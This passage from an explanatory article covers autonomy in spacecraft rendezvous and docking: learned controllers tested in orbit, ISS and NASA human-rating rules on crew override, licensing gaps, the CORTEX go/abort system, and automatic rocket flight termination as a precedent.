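In most of these designs, machine learning does no more than interpret the pictures, and conventional software plans the path and fires the thrusters. A few experiments have used a neural network to steer. On 30 October 2025, researchers from the University of Würzburg tested one on InnoCube, a satellite about the size of a shoebox. The network had learned by trial and error in a simulation. During a test of about nine minutes, it used reaction wheels to turn the satellite to a chosen orientation, and it did so again in later tests.

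The test covered a small part of a rendezvous. InnoCube had no target to find or collide with, and it did not change its orbit. The network controlled three angles, while a docking chaser must control three angles and three distances at once. But the test showed that a controller trained only in simulation could work on a real satellite, whose wheels and sensors never behave exactly like the simulated ones.

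In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory tried a similar method on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. A neural network controlled both the robot's position and its orientation, but the robot was moving slowly in a cabin with astronauts nearby. In another Astrobee test, Stanford researchers used a network only to suggest an initial path. Conventional software then corrected it and determined the final path within limits written by engineers. This roughly halved the planning work.

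Learned guidance for a whole approach remains at an earlier stage. Banker and colleagues describe theirs as still under development on the ground. They plan to draw on earlier work that puts a conventional safety rule between a network and the thrusters. One such rule limits the closing speed to

*√(braking acceleration × distance to the keep-out zone)*

If the chaser can brake at 0.01 metres per second every second and is 8 metres from the zone, it may close at no more than 0.28 metres per second, a speed from which it can stop in 4 metres, half the distance left. If the network commands a higher speed, the rule changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the chaser within the limit. Like the monitor in a camera-guided landing, the rule is conventional software that engineers can check. But it needs the correct distance, which DART's software did not have when DART hit MUBLCOM.

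## Deciding when people must approve a spacecraft's approach

An aviation regulator approves an airliner's landing system once, as part of the aircraft's design, and that approval covers every aircraft built to the design. No regulator does this for a spacecraft's docking system. Permission to approach depends on what the spacecraft is visiting, who is aboard and which country is responsible for it.

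| Approach | Who gives permission | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship to the International Space Station | NASA and its station partners | Safety reviews before launch, then the ship's condition at each hold point |
| Ship carrying NASA astronauts | NASA | The design, for a particular class of mission, and readiness for each flight |
| Commercial craft to a satellite | The satellite's owner and one or more governments | A contract and national licences |

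### Visiting the International Space Station

The station's rules define a catastrophic hazard as one that could kill or disable someone, or destroy the station, a crewed ship or a major NASA ground facility. According to NASA, a visiting ship must prevent such an outcome even after two failures. It must prevent a critical hazard, such as a minor injury or damage to another visiting ship, even after one failure.

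To tolerate two computer failures, a spacecraft can use four voting computers. Three are not enough, because after one fails, neither of the remaining two can outvote the other. Designers can also combine different kinds of protection, as they did on Europe's ATV, which had a separate escape computer.

NASA reviews a new ship's requirements, its preliminary and final designs, and its readiness for a demonstration flight. NASA says the most debated requirements have included a second source of distance and closing speed, and ways for the station's crew to monitor the approach. The 1997 collision at Mir, where the pilot had no continuous reading of distance or speed, is a good argument for both. NASA's *Interface Definition Document (IDD) for International Space Station (ISS) Visiting Vehicles (VVs)* (2000), which sets the formal interface rules, covers only newly designed ships, not the Shuttle,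 Soyuz or Progress.

In about 1996 the station programme decided that a new ship could visit on its first flight if it demonstrated its abilities in steps. SpaceX later asked to combine two planned Dragon demonstrations into one, and SpaceNews reported that the station partners would help decide whether to allow the approach. In May 2012 Dragon first passed about 2.5 kilometres below the station while controllers tested its navigation and its ability to abort. The controllers studied the results and let it approach the next day.

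On a routine visit, the spacecraft's own control centre confirms that the craft is working properly, and NASA's flight director decides whether it may leave each hold point. *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* (2026) describes close approaches as still relying heavily on people. They rely on people more for permission than for steering, since Dragon flies itself to the port once controllers have let it into the 200-metre keep-out sphere.

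### Ships with people aboard

Human-rating is NASA's process for deciding whether a spacecraft is safe enough to carry its astronauts. Each certificate covers only particular missions. A NASA spokesman told Spaceflight Now in 2010 that people might otherwise think a ship certified for flights to the space station was also safe to fly to the Moon or Mars.

The current technical rules are in a December 2023 standard that supports an older directive, NPR 8705.2C. NASA's list of directives gives July 2025 as its expiry date, but no replacement is known, and NASA's guide to human-rating names both documents.

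Under NASA's standard, the crew must be able to "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft". The standard makes exceptions for the part of the climb through the atmosphere where heat and structural loads leave no useful choice of path, and for times when the crew has nothing to steer with, such as when the spacecraft is hanging under parachutes. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command the flight-control system directly, so a menu of manoeuvres chosen by the guidance software is not enough.

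The crew must also be able to override high-level software, including an automatic abort, but only when "the transition to manual control of the system will not cause a catastrophic event". Suppose a ship is braking automatically 2 metres from a port, closing at 0.1 metres per second. If switching to manual control interrupted the thrusters for five seconds, the ship would drift half a metre, and the crew might have time to correct this. At 1 metre per second, the same interruption would cause a collision, so the designers could block the override.

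Because the crew can make mistakes, the rules require the spacecraft to survive at least one accidental command, even after something else has failed. It must also tolerate at least one failure that could otherwise be catastrophic, a less strict requirement than the one for spacecraft visiting the station.

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets nearly identical rules on manual control and override for deep-space craft other than Orion, such as lunar landers. It gives a strong reason for them: if every computer runs the same program, one unexpected condition can stop them all at once, and voting among them cannot help. Manual control is then a useful backup if the pilot's commands don't pass through the failed program.

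Both documents require that the crew be able to take over, but neither requires them to do so. If an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, the crew must at least be able to command it to hold, continue or break off the approach.

NASA increasingly buys flights from companies, which makes these rules harder to enforce. Its independent safety panel called for stronger oversight in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The FAA's rule *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act Incorporation* (2024) added requirements for companies flying government astronauts, but the agency licenses launches and re-entries, not dockings.

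### Licensing a commercial approach

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space. In the United States, the FAA covers launch and re-entry, the Federal Communications Commission covers radio, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses cameras that can photograph the Earth. Together they can examine much of a servicing mission, but none has clear general authority to judge the approach and docking. A presidential order in August 2025 required the Department of Commerce to propose a way to authorise missions that fall into this gap. As far as is known, no law has since given one agency the whole job.

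Europe has more detailed technical advice. Manufacturers, operators, insurers and national agencies helped ESA write its close-approach guidelines (ESA, 2023), which it released in October 2021 and updated in 2024. The guidelines are not law by themselves, but any country may use them when licensing a mission, and ESA is building them into the engineering standards that European space contracts often cite.

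The guidelines let either controllers or the spacecraft approve continuing the approach at a decision point. Comellini and colleagues suggest checking that the navigation estimate has settled, that old and new sensors agree, that the thrusters work and that enough propellant remains.

The guidelines also limit the probability of a collision, which is hard to calculate. Comellini, Vasconcelos and McHugh (2024), in *Verification and Validation of Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Safety*, studied a planned service for communications satellites. They put the chance of a collision during a one-hour approach between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 2,500, depending on how often radiation disrupts the electronics. At 50 approaches a year, that means one collision every 500 years or every 50 years. Showing the lower probability by simulation, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 75,000 runs without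 a collision, and the simulation would have to be realistic. The industry has no agreed method for this yet.

The international standard, ISO 24330, *Space systems* (2022), is broader still. It covers matters such as trained operators, resilient software, notifying governments and sharing information about faults. An industry group of 26 companies wrote the first drafts. The standard sets out principles that more detailed standards are meant to follow, so complying with it does not show that a particular docking system is safe.

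*In Your Space*, by Reesman and Rogers, proposes the station's visiting rules as a model for everyone, including rules on how far people on the ground should intervene. Keep-out zones would transfer well, but two-failure tolerance may be too expensive for a small satellite inspecting debris, since nobody is aboard either one.

### Whether software should give the go

Software can already stop an approach by itself, and ESA's guidelines require this ability inside the keep-out zone. Letting software start the next stage is riskier, because the mission may lose both spacecraft if the software proceeds when it shouldn't, whereas an unnecessary stop loses only time and some propellant.

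The practical case for letting spacecraft approach without human approval is growing. Wijayatunga, Guinane and colleagues (2026) note in *An Autonomous, End-to-End, Convex-Based Framework for Close-Range Rendezvous* that the number of tracked objects in low orbit rose from about 13,700 in 2019 to 24,185 in 2025. More objects mean more possible demand for inspection, repair and removal, and these services could not be cheap if every approach needed a team of controllers.

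Short contact periods also cause delays. With one ground station, a spacecraft that reaches a hold point just after losing contact may wait 83 minutes for permission. If it is waiting 100 metres below its target, holding position for that long requires nearly 2 metres per second of velocity change. More stations or relay satellites would shorten the wait, so the delay depends partly on the budget.

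Distance is a stronger reason to let the spacecraft decide, because money cannot shorten the signal delay. At Mars, the target's condition might change before an answer arrived from Earth. Near the Moon, the delay is only a few seconds, so people can still make the decision as long as they have a link to the spacecraft. NASA's CAPSTONE 02 mission, due for launch in late 2027, will send two small craft there to practise approaches. Its software will plan the approach, arrival and abort manoeuvres on board, according to *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026).

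The first argument against letting software make the go decision is the lack of experience. Even if software had made that decision on 30 approaches to uncooperative targets without a mistake, we could be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate was below one in ten, and no such record exists yet. The failures so far have also been unfamiliar. DART's software relied on a faulty speed reading, and for Starliner the usual retreat might have been more dangerous than docking. A checklist written before either flight probably would not have covered the problem.

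A collision could also create debris that harms people who had no part in the mission. Even a slow collision can break off a solar panel or leave a satellite unable to avoid other traffic. But not every collision does damage. DART's left both satellites unharmed, according to Secure World Foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024).

For now, the best division of responsibility near Earth is for software to abort approaches and for people to approve entry into the keep-out zone. People can also approve several stages at once, provided the software finds that every check has passed.

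### A test of onboard decisions

Wijayatunga and colleagues built CORTEX, a system that makes some of these decisions itself. They note that researchers have studied path planning far more than the choice to go, wait or abort.

CORTEX waits at two hold points, one before it circles the target and one before the final approach. It starts each stage only if the sunlight will last until the stage is complete. If the final approach takes 25 minutes and the target will enter the Earth's shadow in 20, CORTEX waits for the next sunrise.

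During the flight, CORTEX repeatedly compares the spacecraft's position with two sets of limits. Suppose the keep-out sphere has a radius of 10 metres, but the planner treats it as 12. If the spacecraft drifts to 11.5 metres while circling, CORTEX stops it relative to the target and plans a new path. If it drifts inside 10 metres, CORTEX aborts the approach and moves it away to a safe orbit around the target. CORTEX applies similar pairs of limits to the final corridor and the direction of the thruster exhaust.

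The researchers first simulated many approaches with errors in position and thrust, and with some burns missing. In the hardest set, the spacecraft finished an average of 37 millimetres from the intended position, with a standard deviation of 44 millimetres. The average is well within the 100-millimetre sideways offset that a standard docking port allows, but the spread suggests that some runs exceeded that limit.

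They then ran tests with model satellites that float on a thin layer of air over a 3-by-2-metre granite table. The paper's summary reports 18 tests, eight of them with simulated engine or sensor failures, but its introduction reports only eight in total. The average final error was 8 millimetres.

These results are good evidence that the software can replan and retreat in real time, but weaker evidence that it can recognise trouble. Cameras in the room gave the models' positions to within a millimetre, while a spacecraft beside a dead satellite would have to rely on its own, much poorer estimate. The table also allowed no vertical movement, and the researchers chose the faults. Even if CORTEX responded correctly to all eight, that is too few to rule out it being wrong nearly a third of the time.

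### Rockets that destroy themselves

Launch safety offers a precedent, because many rockets now carry software that can destroy them without human approval. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each launch and sent a radio command to destroy the rocket if it threatened people. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first relied on an automatic flight termination system in February 2017. Earlier flights had carried the system while people still decided whether to destroy the rocket.

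The system works as follows:

1. Before launch, analysts calculate boundaries that falling wreckage must not cross, and load them into the system's computers.
2. In flight, the computers use satellite navigation and motion sensors to work out where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped now.
3. If that point crosses a boundary, the computers cut the engines or fire explosive charges. They do the same if they lose reliable position data for long enough that the rocket could have reached a boundary unseen.

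Seconds matter because the landing point moves much faster than the rocket. If we ignore air and the rocket's height, a rocket climbing at 45 degrees would land at a distance of

*speed² ÷ g*

At 1,000 metres per second, that is 102 kilometres. If the rocket gains 20 metres per second every second, the landing point moves 2 kilometres in half a second and 21 kilometres in five seconds. If a safety officer needs five seconds to notice, decide and send the command, the boundaries must be set much further from towns, which leaves rockets that are working properly less room to fly.

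The FAA approves the system as part of a launch licence. Where a failure could seriously endanger the public, the onboard equipment must be at least 99.9 per cent reliable, with 95 per cent confidence. It would take about 3,000 successful launches to show that by launches alone, so companies rely on redundant design and on testing the parts. They must also justify the boundaries for each flight. For crewed rockets, NASA's standard also requires a destruct command to trigger the crew's escape first, with enough delay for them to get clear.

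Neither people nor software has a perfect record. In May 2017 safety officers lost data from a healthy Electron rocket because a contractor had set up ground equipment wrongly, so they destroyed the rocket. In April 2023 the automatic system on the first full Starship flight sent the command to destroy the rocket, but it took about 40 seconds to break up.

Flight termination is a good precedent for an automatic docking abort because both follow a few measurable limits that people set in advance, and neither leaves time for discussion. It is a weaker precedent for an automatic go, which requires judging that everything important is working, including things nobody thought to measure. Developers could still copy the way SpaceX introduced its system. Software could record its own go or no-go on every approach while controllers kept the decision. After 300 approaches without a wrong go, developers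 could be 95 per cent confident that the software made that mistake on fewer than 1 in 100 approaches.
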